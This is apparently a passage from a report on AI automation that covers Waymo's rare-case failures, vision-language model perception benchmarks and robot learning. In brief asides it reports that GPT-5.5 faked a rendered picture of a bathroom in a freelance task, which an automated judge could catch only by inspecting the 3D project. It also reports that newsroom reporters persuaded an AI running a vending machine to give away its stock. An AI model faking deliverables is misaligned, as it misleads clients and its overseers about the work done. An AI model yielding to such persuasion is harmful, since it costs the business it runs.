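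Any driving instructor could have listed stopped school buses, floods and roadworks in advance, so failures like these are not evidence that developers can't imagine the cases. They are difficult because each comes in many versions, and a system that handles most of them can still fail on the next. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses and drive into floods, so a list of incidents can't show that Waymo's cars do either more often than people.

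New problems are likely as the fleet grows, even if the cars are improving. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars keep meeting situations they aren't prepared for. If new kinds of case follow the lighter of the two tails in the earlier table, a tenfold increase in both Waymo's total and weekly mileage cuts the share of cases that are new by a factor of about three but triples the number of new cases each week. Crashes follow the same pattern. The Los Angeles Times' own analysis, in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), finds that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it added cars.

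### How services launched with the long tail unsolved

Waymo launched its service before its cars could drive everywhere. A company can start with a narrow "operational design domain", the engineering term for the conditions in which a system is allowed to work. In a new city, Waymo first has people drive its cars to map the streets. It then tests the software with a specialist behind the wheel, and later with nobody behind the wheel and only employees as passengers. In Houston, it admitted people from a waiting list in February 2026 and everyone else in August.

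Limiting where a driverless car operates avoids some rare cases without solving them. A car that never leaves Phoenix will not encounter snow, and one that stays off freeways will not encounter a police traffic break at 65 miles an hour. The company can also stop driving in conditions that prove too hard. Before the November ban, Waymo allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). It launched in Denver in September but was still testing its cars in snow in late November (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*, 2026).

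Because of these limits, rides that could have used a freeway take longer, and a taxi service that shuts down in a storm is unavailable just when many people want a taxi. San Antonio's riders had no Waymo service for five months after cars became stuck on flooded roads, according to UA.News' *Tesla launches robotaxi service in San Antonio*.

Remote assistants handle some of the remaining rare cases. The car sends a request for help and its camera images to a person, who might confirm that a road is closed or suggest a way round a parked lorry. The assistant does not steer, because a connection delay would make that dangerous at speed. If Waymo's figures of about 70 assistants and 3,000 cars are typical, one person can support more than 40 cars, so the service can save labour even though the cars still need people.

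If no answer comes, the car stops, preferably at the side of the road. This makes an imperfect system tolerable, because stopping when the system is uncertain is much less dangerous than acting on a guess. But stopping can also cause harm, as it did when Cruise's car moved to the kerb and when Waymo's cars stood still at dark intersections.

Neither measure helps if the software doesn't detect the problem. If a car mistakes a closed lane for an open one, that mistake won't trigger a stop or a request for help. The freeway failures are therefore more worrying than the power cut, although the power cut disrupted far more people.

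### What carries over to office agents

Stopping is usually easier for an AI agent doing office work than for a driverless car. An agent that can't work out an invoice can leave it in a queue overnight, whereas a car that stops in the road obstructs traffic. A firm can also have the agent prepare a payment and wait for approval before sending it, but a car in traffic can't wait for someone to approve a left turn. Even in an office, stopping can be dangerous partway through some tasks, such as moving records from one database to another, and it doesn't help after an irreversible action, such as emailing the wrong price to every customer.

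Firms can use remote assistance for AI agents too, and an agent can often wait longer for an answer than a car can. But a person can tell from a photograph whether a road is closed, while checking whether an agent has chosen the right accounting treatment may mean reading the contract, which could take as long as doing the work. In that case, one assistant is unlikely to be able to support 40 agents. Requests for help could also surge. If a bank changes the format of its statements, every agent that reads them may need help on the same morning.

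Restricted areas are harder to copy for AI agents. Waymo's boundary is a line on a map, and a car can detect which side it is on. A firm can restrict an agent to certain suppliers, amounts or forms, which may be enough for routine processing. But many unusual cases look ordinary at first. An email from a regular customer may contain a legal threat in its last paragraph, and the agent has to interpret the email before it can detect that the case is outside its limits. Limits on driving in bad weather have only a loose equivalent, such as turning agents off at the end of the tax year or after a rule change.

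Developers of office agents have the advantage that they can replay thousands of old cases at little cost. Most office mistakes also don't injure anyone, so firms can start with a much higher error rate than Waymo could. But office work includes thousands of different jobs, whereas driving is a single job with much the same rules in every American city. A firm that has identified the unusual cases in its invoices has learned little about those in its employment contracts.

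### A long delay, then fast growth

Waymo opened its first public driverless service thirteen years after the Urban Challenge, and rare cases still force it to take its cars off freeways and out of storms. Its revenue exceeds $350 million a year, but it makes no profit, according to GSMinfo. Its cars carry no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drive in California. Its failures also create work for others. San Francisco's emergency dispatchers spent almost three hours on the phone to Waymo during the power cut, and the city now fences robotaxis off from large events.

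The long tail of rare cases explains only part of the 13 years. Some of the delay came from building basic perception, as Patel suggested, and the laser sensors that made up for weak software were very expensive. Developers also needed permits, and the risk of killing someone made them cautious. An office agent should take less time if it starts with today's models and its mistakes are easy to correct.

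The case for optimism is that Waymo built a large commercial service without solving the long tail of rare cases. Its cars needed to drive well in ordinary conditions, usually stop when they were unsure, and be able to ask a person for help. Its injury record suggests that passengers are safer in such a car than with an average driver, at least on city streets. Once the service worked in a few cities, weekly rides grew tenfold in about two years. A slow start in other kinds of work may therefore be a poor guide to how fast AI will spread after the first dependable service appears.

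## Limits of perception

A driverless car has laser sensors and software built specifically for roads, but an agent doing office work usually has to rely on a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text and answers in text. These models can describe a photograph of a man ironing on a moving taxi, but until recently even the best often failed at tasks that are easy for a small child, such as counting overlapping circles.

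### From pixels to tokens

The model first divides an image into a grid of small squares called patches. If each patch is 16 pixels wide, a 768 × 768 pixel image becomes 48 × 48, or 2,304, patches. A neural network called a vision encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers that also reflects the patches around it. Another layer converts these lists into image tokens, which the language model processes along with the words of the question. Designs vary, and many models merge neighbouring patches to save computing power.

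Visual detail can be lost at several points. Models often shrink large images before dividing them into patches. If a screenshot 3,840 pixels wide shrinks to 1,536, a letter ten pixels high shrinks to four. If the gap between two shapes is narrower than a patch, the encoder has to record it in the same list of numbers as everything else in that patch. Many encoders learned by matching pictures with captions, which rarely mention exact positions or distances.

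Counting is hard partly because patches don't correspond to objects. A patch may contain only part of a coin, or parts of two. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, most models could not correctly count four coins in a photograph, according to Latent Space's *GPT-5's Vision Checkup*.

The language model may also give an answer it learned in training instead of the one in the picture. For example, *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) found that many models tended to answer "10:10" whatever time a clock showed. GPT-5 did so for more than 20% of real clock images, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model, for 73%, although few of the clocks showed that time. Advertisements usually show watches set to about ten past ten, which may explain the error. In *Lost in Time* (2025), a slightly earlier test, all seven models misread clocks showing exactly two, four and five o'clock. Both sets of results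 are more than a year old and may not apply to the newest models.

### Simple shapes in 2024

Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two Claude models on BlindTest, their benchmark of simple pictures of lines, circles and other shapes. The table shows how often the models were right.

| Task | Random guessing | Average of four models | Best of the four |
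|---|---|---|---|
| Do two circles touch or overlap? | 50% | 87% | 94% |
| Which letter has a circle round it? | 6% | 79% | 88% |
| How many nested squares? | 25% | 75% | 92% |
| How often do two lines cross? | 33% | 57% | 75% |
| How many paths join two stations? | 33% | 49% | 58% |
| How many rows and columns? | 5% | 47% | 74% |
| How many overlapping circles? | 20% | 39% | 66% |
| How many overlapping pentagons? | 20% | 31% | 78% |

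The average over all tasks was 58%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with 78%. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues expected people to score 100%.

Expectation seems to have influenced these answers too. Every model counted five circles arranged like the Olympic logo correctly at least 83% of the time, but with six circles, accuracy fell to nearly zero for all but Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted a picture with more than five circles, it answered "five" 99.7% of the time. The models also counted rows and columns almost twice as accurately when each cell of the grid contained a word, perhaps because empty tables are rare in documents.

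Willison (2024) objected to the paper's title and framing, which compared the models to a short-sighted or blind person. The comparison goes too far, since the models could read a long word and count circles that were spaced apart. They struggled with shapes that touched, crossed or lay close together.

A somewhat later model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 73%, still below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (March 2026) still used BlindTest to test basic geometric perception, but newer benchmarks provide better evidence about recent models.

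### Whether the fault is in perception or reasoning

A model can give a wrong answer about a picture even if its encoder recorded the picture accurately. It may have misinterpreted the question, reasoned badly or failed to use information it had. The cause affects how easily developers can fix the error. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues ran several experiments that help to separate the possible causes.

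In one test, researchers moved the shapes apart and asked the same questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy at counting circles rose from 66% to 100%, so it had understood the question and could count that high. In another, they compared Gemini 2.0 Flash with a version that reasons at length before answering. The reasoning version scored 72%, against 73% for the standard version. Its written reasoning began from the same misreading of the picture, and the extra reasoning didn't correct it.

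They then examined two small open models with a linear probe, a very simple classifier trained to answer a question directly from the encoder's output. The probes were more than 99% accurate at judging whether two circles overlapped and at counting where lines crossed. So the encoders had recorded the detail, but the language models had failed to turn it into the right answer. A comparison of two other models supports this. Both had the same encoder, but the one with the much larger language model was far better at naming the circled letter.

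The probe results undermine one of the paper's explanations. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues suggest that models fail because the encoder processes the image before the model processes the question, so it can't focus on the relevant part. But on these two tasks, the encoder's output was good enough without the question. However, the probes covered only the simplest tasks, and each learned to answer a single question, whereas a language model has to handle any question a user asks. Encoders may well lose detail in more crowded pictures.

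Another possible cause is that models have trouble searching a picture step by step. In *VLMs have Tunnel Vision*, Berman and Deng gave models tasks that required comparing two images, jumping from one clue to the next, or following a continuous line. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all failed, although some had done well on earlier tests of simple vision. On two variants of the tasks, they barely beat random guessing. Evidently a model can make out each part of a picture and still be unable to connect the parts.

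Some models might also solve a visual problem but be unable to put the solution into words. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) had image generators draw their answers, such as by marking the route through a maze. The generators showed promise at following lines and spotting small differences, which models that answer in words had struggled to do, but were still unreliable.

These experiments suggest that many mistakes come from how models use visual information rather than from blurred input. Developers may therefore be able to improve the results through training, without inventing a better encoder. In *Kimi K2.5*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI attributes its model's visual abilities to training on images and text together on a very large scale. Moonshot claims that visual and text abilities then "improve in unison", but it is describing its own product.

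### What newer models score, with and without tools

BabyVision, a test that Chen and colleagues published in January 2026, has 388 questions of 22 types, including finding the odd one out, following a line through a tangle and counting the blocks in a 3D stack. Chen and colleagues drew on children's textbooks and tests of visual development, and rejected pictures that required much reading or cultural knowledge. Adults scored 94.1%, while the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%. In a pilot study, it was about 20% behind six-year-olds. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, the best model counted the blocks correctly 20.5% of the time, while people were always right.

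By July, the scores were far higher. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports tests of several leading models, some of which let the models write and run Python programs. ZeroBench is a set of very difficult picture questions, each counted as solved if any of five attempts is right. PerceptionBench is Moonshot's own test of basic visual skills.

| Benchmark | Adults | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
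|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyVision, with Python | 94.1% | 90.5% | 88.9% | 81.2% |
| ZeroBench, without Python | not given | 23% | 17% | 17% |
| ZeroBench, with Python | not given | 46% | 35% | 34% |
| PerceptionBench | not given | 57.2% | 59.7% | 47.2% |

Fable 5 scored only 3.6 points below the adults on BabyVision, a difference of about 14 questions. The benchmark is therefore close to saturated for models that can run code, and the January scores no longer fairly describe what leading systems can do. The rise probably came partly from better models and partly from Python, but Moonshot doesn't report the scores without Python that would separate the two.

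The ZeroBench results do separate them, and here Python doubled the scores of all three models. A program can enlarge part of a picture, measure a gap in pixels or follow a line of one colour, all of which the models do badly unaided. In an example on Moonshot's K2.5 page, the model used code to mark the shortest path through a puzzle. It did not have to trace the path by eye, but it still had to understand what the picture represented.

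These results support the objection that weak vision may not matter much if a model has the right tools. But even with Python and five attempts, Fable 5 failed on more than half of ZeroBench. A model has to notice that part of an image is worth enlarging before it can crop that part. Code can find every black line on a building plan without distinguishing walls from dimension lines, folds or stains.

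Python made less difference on MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level questions with images, where it raised Fable 5's score from 81.2% to 86.5%. Such tests probably depend more on knowledge than on visual perception, so high scores are not good evidence that a model sees well. Chen and colleagues point to an earlier finding that models could score 42.9% on MMMU, a related benchmark, without seeing the images.

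The newest models still have difficulty with specialist charts. *DAYJOB*, by the data company Surge AI, includes results from Chartography, a test the company designed using survival curves, contour maps and other graphics from professional work. Gemini 4 Argon scored 71.6%, GPT-6 Astra 71% and Claude Opus 5.5 66.3%. It is hard to judge how serious the errors are without a score from human professionals. The questions also require knowledge of each field and several steps of reasoning, so vision may account for only some of the errors.

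### Operating software by screenshot

An agent that uses software through the screen works in a loop. It takes a screenshot, decides where to click or what to type, acts, and takes another screenshot to see what happened. Small errors of position rarely matter when a model describes a photograph, but an agent that clicks slightly too low in a menu may choose "Delete" instead of "Duplicate".

When OSWorld 2.0 came out in June 2026, agents reportedly completed no more than 20.6% of its computer tasks in full. Astra's 72.6% includes partial credit, so the difference between the two figures does not measure its progress since June. An agent that met seven of ten requirements on every task would score 70% with partial credit but complete none of the tasks in full.

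On partial credit, which is a safer comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%, about seven points below Astra. The gain in speed was larger. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra took about 40 minutes per task and Sol took about 75. For work that can run overnight, 40 minutes may be fast enough, and an employer would probably care more about whether the task was finished.

An agent can often avoid using the screen. It can change a spreadsheet file with a few lines of code instead of finding the right cell in a picture, and many business programs let other software read and change records directly. When Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-5 on the Remote Labor Index in 2025, it completed 1.7% of projects by typing commands and 0.8% by operating the screen. That is four projects against two, too small a difference to prove much, but it suggests that access to a screen did not help GPT-5 at the time.

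Direct interfaces are a good way around weak vision for a firm whose records are already in modern software. They help less with old programs and supplier websites that can only be used through the screen. They also don't help an agent judge the appearance of work that people will look at. An agent can build a slide entirely in code and never discover that the last line of text runs off the edge.

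### Plans, 3D models and live events

In much of the Remote Labor Index, clients pay for visual results. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues classified the reasons judges gave in about 400 evaluations. Poor quality affected 45.6% of deliverables, missing or incomplete parts 35.7%, corrupted or unusable files 17.6%, and inconsistencies 14.8%. Some deliverables had more than one of these problems. Corrupted files have little to do with perception, so better vision would have prevented only some of the failures. But Mazeika and colleagues also found that many agents couldn't check and correct their own work, especially in architecture, game development and web development, where checking means looking at the result and trying it out.

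Some agents produced floor plans that did not match the client's sketches. Reading documents has since become one of AI models' stronger visual skills. In Moonshot's July tests, five leading models scored between 86% and 91% on OmniDocBench, which tests how well models extract the contents of document pages. Mistakes are harder to notice on a plan than in text, where the surrounding words often reveal them. If an agent reads 3.60 metres on a scan as 3.80, its drawings can still be neat and consistent, and the client will discover the error only when a new wardrobe doesn't fit.

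Other agents delivered pictures of a house that changed from one view to the next, mostly when they used image generators, which produced each view separately. Better perception might have helped them notice, but rendering all four views from a single 3D model would have avoided the problem. Current AI systems can be very good at building 3D models. news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports scores of 96.2% for Opus 5.5 and 95.9% for Astra on a test of computer-aided design with tools, though the figures come from Moonshot and nobody has checked them independently. The same two systems complete only about a fifth of the freelance projects, which suggests that correct geometry is a small part of what clients want.

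A person still has to inspect the finished 3D model from several sides, because software can't yet do this reliably. In July, the Center for AI Safety attributed many of its automated judge's mistakes to weak computer use. To discover that GPT-5.5 had faked its picture of a bathroom, a judge had to open the 3D project and examine the shapes. A judge that can't reliably operate the design program will pass the work because the picture looks good.

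A model usually examines only some of the frames in a video, so it can miss brief events. If it takes one frame a second, it has a one-in-five chance of catching something that lasts a fifth of a second, although it can go back over a recording and look more closely. On Video-MME, a test of questions about recorded videos, four leading models scored between 86% and 90% in the results on Moonshot AI's model card. The scores are so close that the benchmark is no longer much use for ranking the strongest models. The models also had the subtitles, so they could answer some questions by reading.

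An agent can't look again at a live event, which makes it hard to playtest a real-time game, one of the Center's two examples of quick jobs that agents could not do in July. If a game runs at 60 frames a second, an agent that takes a screenshot every three seconds sees only one frame in 180. By the time it decides to jump, its character may already have fallen. Greater accuracy on still images would not shorten this delay.

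Transcribing music, the Center's other example, may require hearing rather than sight. The tool that the Center gave its agents for operating a computer returns screenshots, so an agent working from a recording would have to analyze the sound with software, perhaps as a graph of pitch over time. Astra's large improvement at transcribing printed string quartets doesn't show how well it would transcribe by ear, because the notes in that task are already on the page.

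A game developer could work around the delay by slowing the game down or pausing it while the agent decides what to do. The agent could then find a missing wall or a level that is impossible to finish. But it couldn't tell whether the jump button feels sluggish at full speed, which is one of the things playtesters check.

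## Work that needs a body, and why robots lag

An AI agent with perfect eyesight still couldn't fix a leaking tap without a body. The best-known estimate of how much work requires someone to be there comes from early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, found that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home. These jobs pay better than the rest and account for 46% of all US wages.

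### How much work needs a body

Dingel and Neiman used O*NET, a US government database in which workers describe what their occupations involve. They ruled out an occupation if, for example, most people in it worked outdoors every day, or if handling objects or operating vehicles was very important to the job. They counted the people employed in the rest. Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?* notes that they regard 37% as an upper limit, since an occupation they didn't rule out can still need somebody on site for another reason.

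The limit applies to whole jobs rather than tasks, so a plumber who spends Friday afternoons on quotes and invoices counts as entirely physical. In 2025 Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, had a language model classify the tasks in O*NET. He estimated that people could do 34% of tasks remotely, but that the five most important tasks could all be done remotely in only 13% of occupations. The McKinsey Global Institute estimated in November 2025 that existing technology could in theory do the tasks that fill 57% of US working hours, 44% with software agents and 13% with robots. A firm might still find that technology too slow or too expensive.

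The 46% share of wages also doesn't measure what the economy would produce if machines did all remote work. In CEPR's *How many jobs can be done at home*, Dingel and Neiman warn that jobs done at home and jobs done on site probably depend on each other.

Jobs also need a body for different reasons. A plumber needs hands. A night guard needs to be on site, but cameras and a loudspeaker might do much of the job. A notary could often work by video, but the law may require a person, and a bereaved family may want a human funeral director even where the law doesn't require one. Dingel and Neiman's tests rule out all of these jobs without distinguishing between them, including many that involve working directly with the public. Better robot hands would help automate only work like the plumber's, and software might take over some of the rest sooner than the 37% figure suggests.

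### Software that borrows a body

An agent can also get physical work done by asking people to do it. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In this experiment, called Project Vend, the model chose the stock, set prices and messaged customers, while Andon's staff filled the fridge. The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it paid for them and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. Later that year, newer models with better tools for tracking costs mostly stopped the losses. But when the *Wall Street Journal* installed a similar machine in its newsroom, reporters persuaded the AI running it to give away its stock.

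None of these failures was related to the lack of a body. Restocking a fridge is easy to delegate because nearly anyone can do it from a one-line message. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for errands in the same way, though far more people signed up than there were errands.

Skilled physical work is harder to delegate, apparently because knowing the right step is not enough to carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of biology tasks over eight weeks. Some had help from AI models, and the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, against 6.6% in the other group. The difference is about one person, so the trial could not have detected a moderate benefit, and the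 AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. The models dated from mid-2025, and current ones might help more.

Models don't need the novice if the laboratory is built for machines. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The model designed more than 36,000 reactions and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. The robots there move liquid between standard plastic plates, which takes precision but very little improvisation.

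A model can also operate a robot whose maker has already solved the hard part of movement. In August 2025, Anthropic had two teams of employees program a robot dog, one with Claude's help. The dog could already walk, so the job was mostly programming. Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do it alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot. Less than a year later, Opus 4.7 worked without human help and was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team on all the tasks the participants had completed.

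### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to give computers an adult's ability at intelligence tests or draughts, and very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. The usual explanation is that natural selection had hundreds of millions of years to improve movement and very little time to improve algebra, so movement feels easier to us. Physical Intelligence, a US company that builds AI models for robots, points out that our ancestors faced physical challenges every day but rarely had to calculate integrals.

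This explains well why people misjudge which tasks are difficult, but it is worse at predicting which tasks are difficult for machines. Animals walked long before anybody folded a shirt, so if a skill's age decided its difficulty, moving around should be harder for robots than handling objects, but it is easier. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) assessed robots task by task for Epoch AI in February. Robots were already delivering food, moving goods around warehouses and inspecting underwater pipes commercially, but none had managed more than fragments of cooking a simple meal or assembling IKEA furniture.

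Rivière and Denain attribute the difference between navigation and manipulation to tolerance for error. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it picks up a glass. Navigation is also easier to simulate accurately because it involves no contact forces.

Drone racing also fits poorly with the evolutionary account, because it demands the fast perception and control that Moravec thought hard for machines. Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* describes MonoRace, a drone from Delft University of Technology with one camera and a small onboard computer. It flew two laps of a championship course in 16.56 seconds, faster than three former human world champions. Its controller had learned from millions of attempts in a simulator. A rigid frame moving through air is fairly easy to simulate, and lap time is an unambiguous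 score. Ease of practice and a tolerance for small errors seem to predict what robots can learn better than how long ago the skill evolved.

Evolution may also matter because it has already adapted a toddler's body and nervous system to tasks like picking up a cup, which the toddler can then learn with modest practice. A robot has to get everything from its designers and its training data.

### How a robot model learns

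Most leading robot companies now use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* traces the approach to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. Google built it by further training a vision-language model to produce robot movements. In one test, the robot moved a can of Coca-Cola to a photograph of Taylor Swift when told to. The robot data that taught the model to move a can didn't include Swift, but the model had learned to recognize her from internet data.

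The movement part usually starts with teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot by remote control. A recording of this pairs what the cameras saw at each moment with the movement the person made next. Training then adjusts the model to bring its own movements closer to the recorded ones, for example by reducing this quantity:

loss = average of |predicted movement − demonstrated movement|

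How a model outputs movements can matter as much as the data. OpenVLA, an open model, originally produced the numbers that make up a movement one at a time. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a revised version that predicts several steps of movement together and trains with the loss above. The revised version's success rate on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, was 97.1%, up from 76.5%, and it produced movements 26 times as fast.

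Demonstrations mostly show what to do when things go well. A skilled operator rarely drops a sock behind the machine, so the model gets few examples of how to recover one. A small error also puts the robot in a scene slightly unlike its training data, which makes another error more likely. Physical Intelligence says it isn't hard to get a robot to succeed half the time with demonstrations alone, but very hard to get it to succeed every time.

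Simulation makes practice almost free, which is why it worked so well for the racing drone. But cloth, cables, food and people are much harder to simulate than a drone in flight. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes how Fetch Robotics tested its warehouse robots in a simulation where workers always went to the nearest robot. Real workers didn't, and this small difference badly hurt the software's performance.

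Video of people doing chores is cheaper than teleoperation and shows many more homes. But it doesn't record how hard a person gripped a plate, and a human hand moves differently from a robot's. Figure, a US maker of humanoid robots, still plans to spend a billion dollars in a year paying people to film themselves at tasks such as folding laundry, according to Koetsier (2026), in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump In Robot Chore*. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that in an early test, Figure's robots completed 56% of trials in 30 homes they had never been in, tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. A model trained without the human data completed 9%. Figure kept the other training conditions the same, so this is fairly good evidence that human data helps, though the company ran the test itself.

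Reinforcement learning lets a robot improve through practice. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), it raised average success on four real-robot tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. The survey reports that RECAP, a Physical Intelligence method that combines demonstrations, practice and expert corrections, more than doubled working speed on the hardest task it was tried on and roughly halved the failure rate. That is a large gain, but going from 90% to 99% success takes more than three such halvings. Practice on real robots is also slow, because after every attempt a person or machine has to reset the task, for example by putting clothes back in a basket, and judge whether the attempt succeeded.

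### The data gap and the sense of touch

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, argued in *Science Robotics* in August 2025 that robots have far too little data to repeat the success of language models. He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, and called the shortfall in robotics a "100,000-year data gap".

Recent data collection is still small compared with Goldberg's total of about 877 million hours. Observer's *LG Chairman Koo Kwang-mo Takes His Nvidia Robotics Deal to Tennessee* (2026) reports that the Korean manufacturer LG is aiming for about 500,000 hours of real and simulated robot data by the end of the year. Maniformer, a Chinese company founded in February, has collected more than a million hours, according to ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck*. It pays people about $12 for each usable hour of housework they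 record with its grippers. At that rate, Figure's billion dollars would buy about 83 million hours, nearly a tenth of Goldberg's total.

Hours are a poor measure of training data, so money can't close the gap as easily as it could if only the number of hours mattered. A video contains far more raw data than a page of text, but the thousandth hour of folding towels teaches a robot much less than the first. Goldberg proposed using conventional engineering to build robots good enough to sell, then collecting data while they work, as Waymo did with its cars.

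In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot vacuum maker iRobot, argued that more video won't do much to teach robots dexterity because it leaves out touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors. Brooks cites an experiment in which numbing a person's fingertips made lighting a match take about four times as long, even though the person could still see. Engineers had huge stores of recorded images and speech to train on, but there is nothing similar for touch.

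Some results count against Brooks. LeRobot's *Unfolding Robotics* describes a project that taught robot arms to fold clothes using only cameras and joint positions. Physical Intelligence's robot has put a key in a lock and turned it, which the person who set that challenge thought extremely hard without force sensing. But folding tolerates small errors, and Physical Intelligence averaged only about 52% success over that set of challenges. Firms that need precision all day do use force sensing. City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors* describes a Flexiv robot that installs memory cards in a Shanghai factory, guided by vision and force. Touch may be more necessary for doing a delicate task quickly and reliably than for doing it once.

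People who expect more data and larger models to work can point to some tasks that robots completed much sooner than predicted. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson set 15 household challenges, such as hanging up a dress shirt, and expected them to take years. The company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*.

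There are also signs that robot models are starting to transfer skills. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence argue that varied data is the key, though they don't think simulated data alone is enough. In April 2026, Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* introduced a model that the company says can do some tasks absent from its training data. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the model folded T-shirts with 80% success on an industrial robot, although nobody had collected folding data for that robot. The company says experienced human operators did about as well on their first try with the same robot.

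A result like this would shorten the long tail of rare cases, since each new robot or appliance would no longer need its own data. But it is fragile, because success can depend on how the instructions are worded, and a household that bought such a robot would have to work out the wording itself. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup, says its new robot brain can* reports that π0.7 succeeded at an air fryer task only 5% of the time until researchers spent half an hour rewording the instructions, after which it succeeded 95% of the time.

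### Language models at the controls

Since September 2026, general-purpose models have unexpectedly become some of the best robot controllers on benchmarks. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that GPT-6 Astra can specify the exact positions a gripper should move to, whereas earlier language models mostly gave high-level instructions to a separate robot model. Astra briefly led the simulation leaderboard of *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark that also has tests on real robots. But it had to pause for seconds at a time to plan its next movement. MonoRace, by comparison, sends its propellers 500 commands a second.

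Astra's lead also depended on the choice of tasks. It did very well on tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest number, and badly on those that needed precision, such as putting tubes in a rack. Specialised robot models had the opposite strengths. By December 1, a model from the Chinese company Manifold AI was in first place, but its average success rate was only 36.05%, according to 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026).

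In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), nine language models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice attempts at a task and kept only its own notes and code, then made ten scored attempts in new rooms. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, did best, with 61 successes in 100 attempts. It always succeeded at playing a melody on a toy piano and adding numbers on an abacus. In the navigation tests, all nine models walked the robot to its destination every time. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

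Grasping was the main weakness. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, notes that whenever a model put a box on a shelf, it did so by pressing the box between the robot's palms without closing the fingers. In a separate test with a breakable dish, seven of the nine models broke it at least once, although they had information that it was fragile. These results fit Moravec's paradox, but the test may exaggerate the problem because the models had to write code for movements that a specialised model would have learned from thousands of demonstrations.

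Robots also struggle with long sequences of actions. On LADDER, a test from the chipmaker Nvidia and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, the best models completed only about a third of tasks that needed eight to ten actions in a row, according to Fakti's *Technology giant NVIDIA and Bulgarian INSAIT have created a new platform*. If the actions were independent, that completion rate would mean each one succeeded about 89% of the time. One of the leading specialised models could move a single object but almost never completed a sequence of five or more actions.

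Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) measures progress by comparing robot models on shared benchmarks. The firm found that the leading model's odds of outscoring π0, a 2024 model, doubled about every five months for two years and have doubled every five weeks since September. But a model can beat an older one at odds of 100 to 1 and still fail to finish a task. On RoboDojo's hardest real-robot tasks, the best language model succeeds one time in ten, and each success takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in computing. Playground sells robot evaluations, so it benefits if the subject seems urgent, but it also publishes the unflattering figures.

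Some of the slowness is easy to fix. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by Robocurve in which Astra used physical robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, Astra succeeded in five of ten attempts, took a median of 16.6 minutes and cost $164 an attempt. When the experimenters let it send several commands at once and adjust the speed, it succeeded in all ten, in four minutes and for $13. Ten attempts each is a small sample, but if the changes had no effect, a difference this large would arise only about 3% of the time.

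### From demonstrations to paid work

A robot video usually shows one task in one room, and it is often sped up. Rivière and Denain therefore ask how reliable and fast the robot was, and whether it had seen the objects before. The table covers similar questions for some of the better-documented cases. Most of the figures come from the companies that built the robots.

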